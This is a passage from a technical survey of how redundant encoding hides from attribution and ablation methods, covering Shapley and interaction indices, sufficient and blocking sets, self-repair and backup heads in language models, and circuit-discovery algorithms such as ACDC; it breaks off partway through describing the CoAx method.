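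It is less clear how far the theorems apply to discrete messages. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but they don't work out the extension. A position that holds only a 0 or a 1 has no nearby values to test. The small codes lead to a similar conclusion without the theorem, because each colour symbol can score 1/3 whether the answer survives any single flip or changes with every one.

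Shapley values are still a legitimate way to divide credit among positions, but they can't replace editing the message and observing the effect. With a finite vocabulary, testing edits is often easy. A message from the three-position code that Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed has only 297 possible single-symbol replacements, so an experimenter can test them all.

### Interactions between positions

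One way to recover the lost information is to score pairs of positions as well. For positions i and j, and a set T of other positions that are intact, the interaction is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This quantity is the effect of restoring both symbols minus the sum of their separate effects. It is negative if the symbols can substitute for each other and positive if they work only in combination. The Shapley interaction index averages it over the possible sets T. With two positions, T can only be empty, so OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The pair score distinguishes these two receivers, while the Shapley value does not.

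The Shapley interaction index fails for the voted copies because it gives zero for every pair. If position 3 is flipped, the receiver needs both positions 1 and 2, and their interaction is +1. If position 3 is intact, either one is enough, and the interaction is −1. The index gives each case a weight of 1/2, so they cancel. In the co-information, one bit of redundancy can cancel one bit of joint coding in much the same way. The related Banzhaf interaction index also gives zero, because it weights all sets T equally and, with three positions, the Shapley index already does the same.

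Dhamdhere and colleagues use the majority of three as an argument against the Shapley interaction index, calling its zeros unexpected. They find its value of −2 for all three positions together equally unintuitive. The scores also no longer add up to the change in payoff once they include interactions, a drawback that *Faith-Shap* (2022) also points out. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index, whose scores do add up to this change. When computed up to pairs, it scores each position by its effect when every other position is replaced, then divides the rest of the change in payoff among the pairs.

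The next table shows both indices for four ways of reading three colour symbols. The second column gives the payoff with zero, one, two and three symbols intact and the rest flipped.

| Rule | Payoff | Shapley value, each symbol | Shapley interaction: pair / triple | Shapley-Taylor: symbol / pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | −1/2 / 1 | 1 / −2/3 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 / −2 | 0 / 1/3 |
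| All three needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 / 1 | 0 / 1/3 |
| Parity | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 / 4 | 1 / −2/3 |

The Shapley-Taylor index doesn't solve the problem of recognizing copies, because it gives the majority rule the same scores as the rule that needs all three symbols, although the receiver can lose a symbol only under the majority rule. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) makes the related objection that this index fails to capture the sign of the interaction for majority functions. The Shapley interaction index distinguishes all four rules, but only if we include the score for the triple. Someone who knows that the symbols are interchangeable can learn more from the payoff column, which shows directly how many symbols the receiver can lose.

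Pair scores can still reveal redundancy in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to predict Boston house prices. Most of the influential pairs of features acted as substitutes. They think this is because the features were correlated.

### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

An explanation can also list sets of positions instead of assigning each position a number. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal blocking set. Replacing symbols in a blocking set can change the output even when all other symbols stay the same, and a minimal blocking set contains no smaller one.

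| Receiver | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two symbols is enough (OR) | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |
| Both symbols needed (AND) | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |
| Voted copies, colour | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Ignored copies or padding, colour | {1} | {1} |
| Parity, colour | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| Voted copies, whole object | {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} | {4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

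These lists describe the voted copies much more clearly than any of the scores. They show that all three colour symbols contribute, that none is necessary, and that any two are sufficient. In the row for the whole object, the shape symbol appears in every sufficient set but no single colour symbol does, so readers are unlikely to mistake the colour symbols' low individual scores for unimportance.

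The two columns determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in it. Every sufficient set must hit every blocking set, because otherwise editing the blocking set could change the output while every symbol in the sufficient set stayed in place. Conversely, if a set hits every blocking set, the positions outside it contain no blocking set, so editing them cannot change the output and the set is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues use this kind of duality, which goes back to work by Raymond Reiter in 1987, to show that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the blocking sets, and vice versa.

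For the voted copies and the whole object, the blocking sets are {4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A set must include position 4 to hit {4} and at least two of the colour positions to hit the three pairs, which gives the three sufficient sets in the table.

Testing single replacements finds only the blocking sets with one member. These members are the necessary positions, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that they are exactly the positions that appear in every minimal sufficient set, which follows from the duality. The duality also implies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal blocking set. Positions 2 and 3 of the ignored-copies code belong to no set of either kind.

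The results depend on which strings the experimenter allows. If the experimenter allows only messages the sender could write, any one colour symbol determines the colour in both copy codes, because the other two must match it. The sufficient sets are then {1}, {2} and {3}, and the lists no longer show that one receiver ignores its copies.

Requiring a set to fix the output in every case may also be too strict. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets that fix the output with at least a chosen probability. A single voted copy fixes the output with probability 3/4 when the other symbols are random, so it qualifies at a threshold of 70% but not at 80%.

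### Finding sets in trained models

Ignatiev and colleagues translated trained ensembles of small decision trees into logical formulas and listed every explanation for every example in six datasets. Listing them took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per example on average, depending on the dataset. The average number of minimal sufficient sets per example ranged from 1.8 for a lending dataset to 59 for a German one.

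They also compared small blocking sets with SHAP scores for a model that had to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from generated ones. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest blocking sets, about 60 of the 784, and compared them with the same number of top SHAP pixels. The two groups had 40% of their pixels in common. This is far above chance, but most of the top SHAP pixels were not in those blocking sets.

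Neural networks are harder to translate into formulas and search. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) applies the same duality to them and notes that finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Modern solvers can often find such a set in practice.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, offer an approximate method that needs only the model's outputs. They look for a "sufficient input subset", a small set of features that keeps the output above a threshold when the experimenter masks everything else, usually with average values. The search has three steps:

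1. Mask features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. When every feature is masked, restore them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form one subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

In one beer review, the method found three separate subsets, each enough on its own for the model to predict a positive score for aroma. Carter and colleagues show that when a model takes the maximum of several separate signals, the method returns one subset per signal. When the model takes the minimum, and so needs every signal, the method returns a single subset containing them all. In these cases, the method can therefore distinguish copies from signals that are needed together.

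The voted copies show how much the explanations depend on the threshold. The soft receiver from the gradient comparison reads each symbol as +1 or −1. Both colours are equally common, so the average value, which serves as the mask, is 0. One intact blue symbol gives a probability of 98.2%, and two give 99.97%. With a threshold of 90%, the method finds three subsets of one symbol each. At 99%, it finds one subset of two symbols and stops, because the remaining symbol isn't enough by itself. The third copy appears in no explanation, although it could replace either of the other two.

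This omission follows from the rule that subsets must not overlap. Carter and colleagues consider the rule crucial for keeping the computation manageable and the explanations few. For voted copies, however, overlapping subsets are needed to show that any two symbols are enough.

### Treating a group as one player

We can also compute Shapley values with a group of positions as a single player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend this for groups of words because it gives the group a proper Shapley value. If the three colour positions are one player and the shape position is another, the receiver needs both, so each gets 1/2. The colour group gets 1/2 whether the receiver takes a majority vote of its symbols or needs only one of them. In the second case, the individual values of the three colour positions added up to only 1/4.

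Grouping also reduces the computation required. Miglani and colleagues used it to explain how a language model classified a film review after seeing four labelled examples. They treated each example as one player, so there were only 16 coalitions, however many words the examples contained. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the answer "Positive", including the positive example.

A group's score does not show the structure inside the group. When symbols are flipped and colour is the payoff, the first three positions get a joint score of 1 in all four codes (voted copies, ignored copies, padding and parity). Choosing the groups therefore requires separate evidence. Mutual-information limits on redundancy can suggest which positions share content, and replacing smaller parts of a group can show which parts the receiver uses.

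### The cost of a 30-symbol message

Testing every combination is easy for four positions but quickly becomes impractical for longer messages. A message of 30 symbols, the maximum length in LazImpa and in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, has 435 pairs of positions, 4,060 triples and about 1.07 billion subsets in total. These are also the numbers of runs needed if each subset is tested with only one replacement. With a vocabulary of 40 symbols, each pair has 39², or 1,521, possible replacements, so testing all of them takes about 660,000 runs per message for the pairs and about 241 million for the triples.

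Changing two symbols at once can reveal a majority vote among three copies, but revealing a vote among five requires changing three. If any one of five copies is enough, all five must change. Finding no effect when testing only pairs therefore does not rule out larger groups of copies.

Shapley values can be estimated with fewer runs by sampling random orders of the positions instead of using every order. Each order of 30 positions needs about 30 runs. For a voted copy with a true value of 1/3, a thousand orders, or about 30,000 runs, give a standard error of about 0.015. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the guaranteed error bounds can be quite loose in practice. Sampling also does not fix the dilution. The search for sufficient input subsets takes even fewer runs, with 465 for the first subset in a 30-symbol message.

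Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the computation needed to measure interactions by first selecting a few features with high integrated-gradients scores and then examining combinations of only those. This is risky for redundant messages because the copies of a fact share credit, so all of them could fall below the cut-off and never be examined in combination.

### Several correct explanations

Even an exhaustive search doesn't produce a single explanation. One analyst may report that the receiver answered "red" because of positions 1 and 2, and another may report positions 2 and 3. Both are right, because both sets are sufficient and minimal. But readers could easily conclude, wrongly, from the first report that the receiver ignores position 3, or from the second that it ignores position 1.

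Publishing all the minimal sets avoids this mistake, but the list can become very long. If a sender wrote the colour in 15 positions and the receiver took the majority value, there would be 6,435 minimal sufficient sets of eight positions each. "Any eight of these 15 positions are enough" conveys the same information, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

An analyst can summarise the minimal sufficient sets with two shorter lists. The first contains the positions that appear in every set, which are necessary, and it is empty for the colour in the voted-copies code. The second contains the positions that appear in at least one set, which can affect the answer under some combination of edits, and it has three entries. Together, the lists show that the receiver uses all three colour symbols but depends on no single one. A reader would still need the sets themselves to know how many symbols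 the receiver can lose.

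## Backup and compensation inside language models

Replacing one symbol in a message can fail to reveal that it encodes a fact if other symbols repeat that fact. Removing one part of a language model can fail to reveal what that part does for the same reason. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP) of neurons, which processes each token's information separately. Every head and MLP adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

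### Where the comparison with messages holds

The residual stream can carry redundant information, as a message can, because several model components write to it and two of them can write the same fact. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models given an image that conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 heads promotes the learned answer. Of the predictions that changed when the whole group was removed, 85.5% did not change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Removing single heads still lowered the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a graded measure detects contributions that are missed by testing only whether the prediction changes, as it does for the voted copies.

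The comparison fails partly because the copies in a finished message are fixed before the edit. If an experimenter changes position 1, positions 2 and 3 still contain what the sender wrote. In a transformer, removing a head in layer 9 changes the input to every later layer, so later heads may produce different outputs. The same could happen with a sender that produces its symbols one at a time, if someone changed its first symbol before it chose the second.

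A message also comes already divided into positions, whereas researchers choose whether to divide a network into layers, heads, neurons or directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that components add to the residual stream in varying amounts. Two neurons that write a fact along the same direction count as two carriers of it when researchers count neurons, but as one when they count directions.

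### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish an ablation's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output if every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes changes in the output that occur because later components respond to the ablation.

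Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with something irrelevant has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This number does not show what the later components did. Suppose head A adds 0.5 to the logit and only one later component, B, also affects it.

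| What B does | B before and after ablating A | Logit before and after | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same fact | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Adds the fact only when A is gone | 0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Opposes A | −0.3, 0 | 0.2, 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Self-repair measures how much later components change after an ablation, which is different from redundancy. When B always adds the same fact as A, the network is redundant, but self-repair is zero because B does not change when A is ablated. When B opposes A, self-repair is 0.3, even though no support for the correct token remains after the ablation.

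McGrath and colleagues describe two extreme cases with a toy network whose output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. If f = −x, which they call erasure, the output is always 0. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, the output is u both normally and when x is set to zero. Setting x to zero therefore doesn't change the output in either case, but only the second network's output preserves the information in u.

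### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on a task called indirect-object identification. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", and the correct continuation is "Anna". As Rushing and Nanda recount, Wang and colleagues found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, others, mostly in later layers, began to do the same job. Wang and colleagues named these "backup name movers".

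Wang and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might favour spare components. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with the output from other prompts.

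They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the examples they show, ablating an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred token. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

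Much of the compensation came instead from late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred token and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variation. Almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs, so it resembles the opponent in the table more than the backup.

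### Self-repair across model families

Rushing and Nanda tested whether these results extended beyond narrow tasks and whole layers. They ablated individual heads on general text, using a million tokens for most models, and found self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

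They also found that the backup name movers sometimes moved names on ordinary text even when the main heads were intact. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backups began to move names on that input too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing. They call the broader idea, that each layer refines a running guess, the iterative inference hypothesis, and they consider it speculative. It does not seem to cover every head, since they mention anecdotally that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, don't appear to be repaired.

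Some repair occurred even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no head or MLP comes after the ablated head. The cause was LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to its length, before the model computes the logits. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which reduces the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. The total effect is then

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

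Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and the scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale produces 0.29 of self-repair without any backup component. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, replacing its output with outputs from other text gave a ratio above 1 in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zeros did so in every case.

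Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and with each token's share capped between 0% and 100%. They advise treating this figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, LayerNorm restores 58% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair.

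They found that a few neurons often do much of the repair, though they give no comparable overall share for neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the top repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Before the ablation, these neurons had often been lowering the model's score for the correct token, and they lowered it less afterwards. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others reducing it. These changes partly cancelled out, so adding up only the top repairers can overstate their role.

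### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these studies mistook an opposition that was already present for a reaction to damage. Comparing an intact model with an ablated one gives only two data points, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one whose contribution changes steadily with its input. Ahmad et al. therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

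Their four main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598. They measured the verdict as the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

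In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the whole model's effect on the verdict. Other units, including neurons, output channels of attention heads and directions from a mathematical decomposition of the weights, were selected because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. Of these other units, 81 came after a core neuron and could respond to it.

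Let a be the core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, the researchers set the neuron to

m − (λ/2)Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two statements, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also have a dose, but the data determines it. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which goes beyond the false statement's normal value. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". An ablation intended to remove information therefore pushes both verdicts toward "false".

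Replacing the activation with its average, say 4, gives λ = 0 for this pair. For a pair with activations of 5.5 and 4.5, the same average gives λ = −2 on the true statement, because the two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as far out as 5.1 with this method. Using the activation from another statement gives a dose near +1 if that statement has the same truth value and near −1 if it has the opposite one. Unintended differences in dose could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens.

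At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later unit r contributed. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, whose core neuron received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, a straight line described most contributions well:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here, *own* is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose, and γ is its response to the core's signal. They call a unit with negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a unit with positive γ a relay.

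Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the neutral dose and almost zero when the core's signal is fully reversed. Its contribution counts against the correct verdict both in the intact model and at the neutral dose, only less strongly at the neutral dose. Someone who compared only these two conditions would mistake the rise of 0.40 for repair.

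Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. The responses were only approximately linear. Curves fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the lines' error at the intermediate doses, and responses usually levelled off beyond λ = −1. Still, a smooth and nearly straight response is hard to reconcile with units that stay inactive until the core fails. The main counterweights also appeared in the versions of the models without instruction training.

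Units whose input weights better matched what the core wrote tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence for the slope.

Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked, and they limit this result to swaps. It is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 30%, because swapping a neuron's value does not shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head often does.

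They then returned to GPT-2 small and the task where researchers first found backup heads. Varying the signal of two main name movers could affect ten of the heads that earlier work had identified. Seven of the ten, including five backups, followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13. The test depends heavily on the measurement in the intact model. Without it, two of the ten heads no longer had a reliable slope, and a head that the intervention could not reach appeared to have one.

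### What remains of backup

The practical warning from earlier studies still holds after the dose study. Ablating a component can have a smaller total effect than the component's direct effect, whether because a backup compensates or because an opposing component weakens. The claim that the model detects the loss and activates a backup to cover it is less well supported.

Even so, the label "counterweight" covers two kinds of behaviour because it depends only on the sign of γ. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own value of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. On the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core is neutral. A neutral core carries no information about the verdict, so the neuron must get its information by another route. It may respond gradually instead of switching on, but it behaves much like a backup. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have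 negative slopes, which are also compatible with this behaviour.

Some counterweights also give substantial support at stronger doses. In Gemma, when the core's signal was fully reversed, one neuron in layer 38 accounted for about 30% of the remaining margin on true statements. If that neuron had only stopped opposing, its contribution could have risen no higher than zero.

Other recent work finds that backup and release from suppression occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads then contribute more, while heads that suppress copied tokens lose almost all of their effect. A second test blocks only the direct route from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. Suppression still weakens, but the backup response disappears. Backup here seems to depend on changes elsewhere in the network, although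 a steady response that travels through intermediate components could produce the same result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small rank much higher in importance after the main name-mover heads are removed.

Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out that some units are truly inactive until an ablation. Their main evidence comes from one task, in which the answer is read at a single token, and from units selected because the units' weights related to truth. A unit whose contribution was zero at moderate doses and then rose sharply would be clear evidence against their account.

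### Removing a direction from every carrier

An ablation can also seem harmless because many neurons write the same feature. Removing one then leaves most of the feature in place, even if later layers don't respond. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, examined this in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feed-forward block's budget goes to units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes some of them readable without further analysis.

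One readable unit in the first layer separates common function tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as names. Deleting its output, or reversing its B input, changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a natural-log measure of prediction loss. Alone, this result would suggest the unit is irrelevant.

Oskin then removed the feature's direction from the layer's whole output. If h is the output and v is a direction of length 1, the operation is

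h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Suppose three neurons add 2, 1 and 3 along v, for a total of 6. Deleting the neuron that adds 1 leaves 5, while projecting out v leaves 0 regardless of which neurons contributed. Removing the direction for function and content words raised loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length, and the increase was 1.6 times as concentrated on function words. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times that from a random direction.

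Oskin concludes that the units are redundant but the features matter, and recommends ablating directions instead of units. The contrast with the single-unit test is strong, but the ratios need careful interpretation. In a model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a random direction may carry very little information, so removing a feature's direction could do many times more damage than removing a random one and still do little damage. Removing a direction also removes any other information along it. The result shows that the model uses something along that direction, but not how many neurons encode the same fact or how few would be enough.

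Deleting larger groups gave further evidence of redundancy. Deleting the special units from one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats across layers, whereas deleting them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16. Components that can replace one another produce this pattern, because those that remain can compensate for the ones deleted. But deleting an equal number of ordinary units at random raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage may come from removing so many units at once.

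This is one preprint from June 2026 about one small model with an unusual architecture, so it does not show how often single-unit tests fail in standard models. Projection is also a form of zero ablation, because it sets the amount along v to zero. If that amount is normally 6 for one kind of word and 2 for another, zero lies outside the normal range, just as it did for the core neuron. Removing a direction solves the problem of several carriers within a layer, but later layers can still respond to its removal.

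## Finding redundant components in circuits

Researchers often ablate components to find a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Most searches keep a part only if changing it alone changes the output, so they can easily miss parts that have copies elsewhere in the network.

### Noising and denoising

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge is a route from one node's output to a later node's input, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. The experimenter supplies pairs of prompts. The clean prompt, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", produces the behaviour, which here is a continuation above 17. The corrupted prompt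 is similar but doesn't call for that behaviour, for example because the first year is 1501. The search has three steps:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into a node, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the output with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

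On this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all from a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues encoded that circuit with 262 edges, so ACDC left out 194 of them. Many of these may be superfluous, because the encoding connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next, but some could be copies that the search discarded.

ACDC relies on noising, which means corrupting one part of an otherwise clean run to see whether the answer changes. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores one part to its clean value, and checks whether the output moves towards the clean answer.

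### The OR-gate test

In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on about the simplest redundant circuit possible. They built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads each write a 1 to the residual stream. The MLP outputs 1 if at least one head writes a 1, using the same formula as the network Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation. Each head's corrupted value was 0, and the correct circuit contains both heads.

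ACDC found only one of the two heads. When it deleted the first head, the output didn't change because the other head still supplied a 1, so ACDC left the first head out. Deleting the second head then changed the output, so ACDC kept it. Which head it keeps depends only on the order of the search. Subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to keep as few parts as possible without losing accuracy, also found one head, along with several unnecessary nodes. A third method, HISP, ranks heads by a gradient-based score. It found neither head because the unit is saturated.

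The same procedure would delete whichever of the three colour symbols in the voted-copies code it tried first and keep the other two. The result is a minimal sufficient set, but it leaves out a symbol the receiver uses.

Conmy and colleagues consider this problem easy to fix and not a priority. They argue that researchers should focus on real language models, where it is less clear which improvements will help. They also note that a later gradient method was very effective despite being no better at finding OR gates. However, in their main comparison they score methods by how closely they match circuits that people found by hand. If the manual circuit omits a redundant copy, a method that also omits it is not penalized.

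### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended this test into a general analysis. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, defined by how a node uses its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They claim that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but that only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

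The proof considers two inputs, A₁ and A₂, that feed one node. If the node is an OR gate, corrupting either input in a clean run changes nothing because the other is still present. Restoring either input in a corrupted run activates the node, so denoising detects both. If the node is an AND gate, corrupting either input in a clean run switches it off, so noising detects both. Restoring only one input in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still missing. If the node is an ADDER gate, each input changes the sum regardless of the other, so either method detects both.

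The table shows these cases with every input set to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The last two rows show the same test for a majority vote and for parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1.

| Node | Clean output | One input noised | Corrupted output | One input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
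| Majority of three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither method detects any input to the majority vote, because changing one input does not change the result. Both detect every input to the parity node, so it looks like an ADDER gate. The three gates describe the simplest kinds of redundancy and joint coding, but not every way a node can combine its inputs.

The search method also affects which redundant components are found. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from a gradient while all other edges keep their original values, so with noising it misses both inputs to an OR gate. ACDC finds one input because it leaves earlier deletions in place. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges, also finds only one, because including the second would make the circuit larger without making it more accurate.

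Chen and colleagues propose scoring every edge using both noising and denoising. In ACDC, this means adding the two changes in KL divergence and comparing the sum with the threshold, which roughly doubles the computation. To label the gates, they compare a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND, edges found only by denoising count as OR, and edges found by both count as ADDER.

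Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including indirect-object identification, and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, as we would expect if the noising circuits had left copies behind. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Over 30 seeds, two 5,000-edge noising circuits for indirect-object identification differed on 127 more edges than two combined circuits did with ACDC, and on about 510 more with EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues observe that this gap grows with circuit size, which they attribute to finding more OR gates. However, the gap barely changes as a share of circuit size, at about 3% for ACDC and 8% to 10% for EdgePruning.

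The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly better. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mostly theoretical and that this result makes it hard to show their circuits are superior. But a circuit that omits a spare copy should reproduce normal behaviour just as well, so this comparison was unlikely to favour the combined circuits.

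The gate labels are less reliable. In the circuits found with ACDC, OR gates almost always received edges from components with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one later head, while AND gates usually combined different functions. This pattern makes sense, but the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, many ADDER edges appear only there and count as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size. But when the sizes are exactly equal, the numbers of AND and OR edges must also be equal, because each circuit has the same number of edges that the other lacks. The nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges they report for ACDC are therefore weak evidence of how common OR gates are in the model.

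### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of edges would find any redundant group but is impractical in a large model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this exhaustive search by starting with a primary set of components that researchers already consider important. Its method, CoAx, looks for components that matter more once the primary set is ablated. CoAx is designed to address self-repair, which can make important components look minor in ablation tests, as Rushing and Nanda point out.

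For a primary set S and a candidate head u, CoAx compares two ablations:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record how the logits change.
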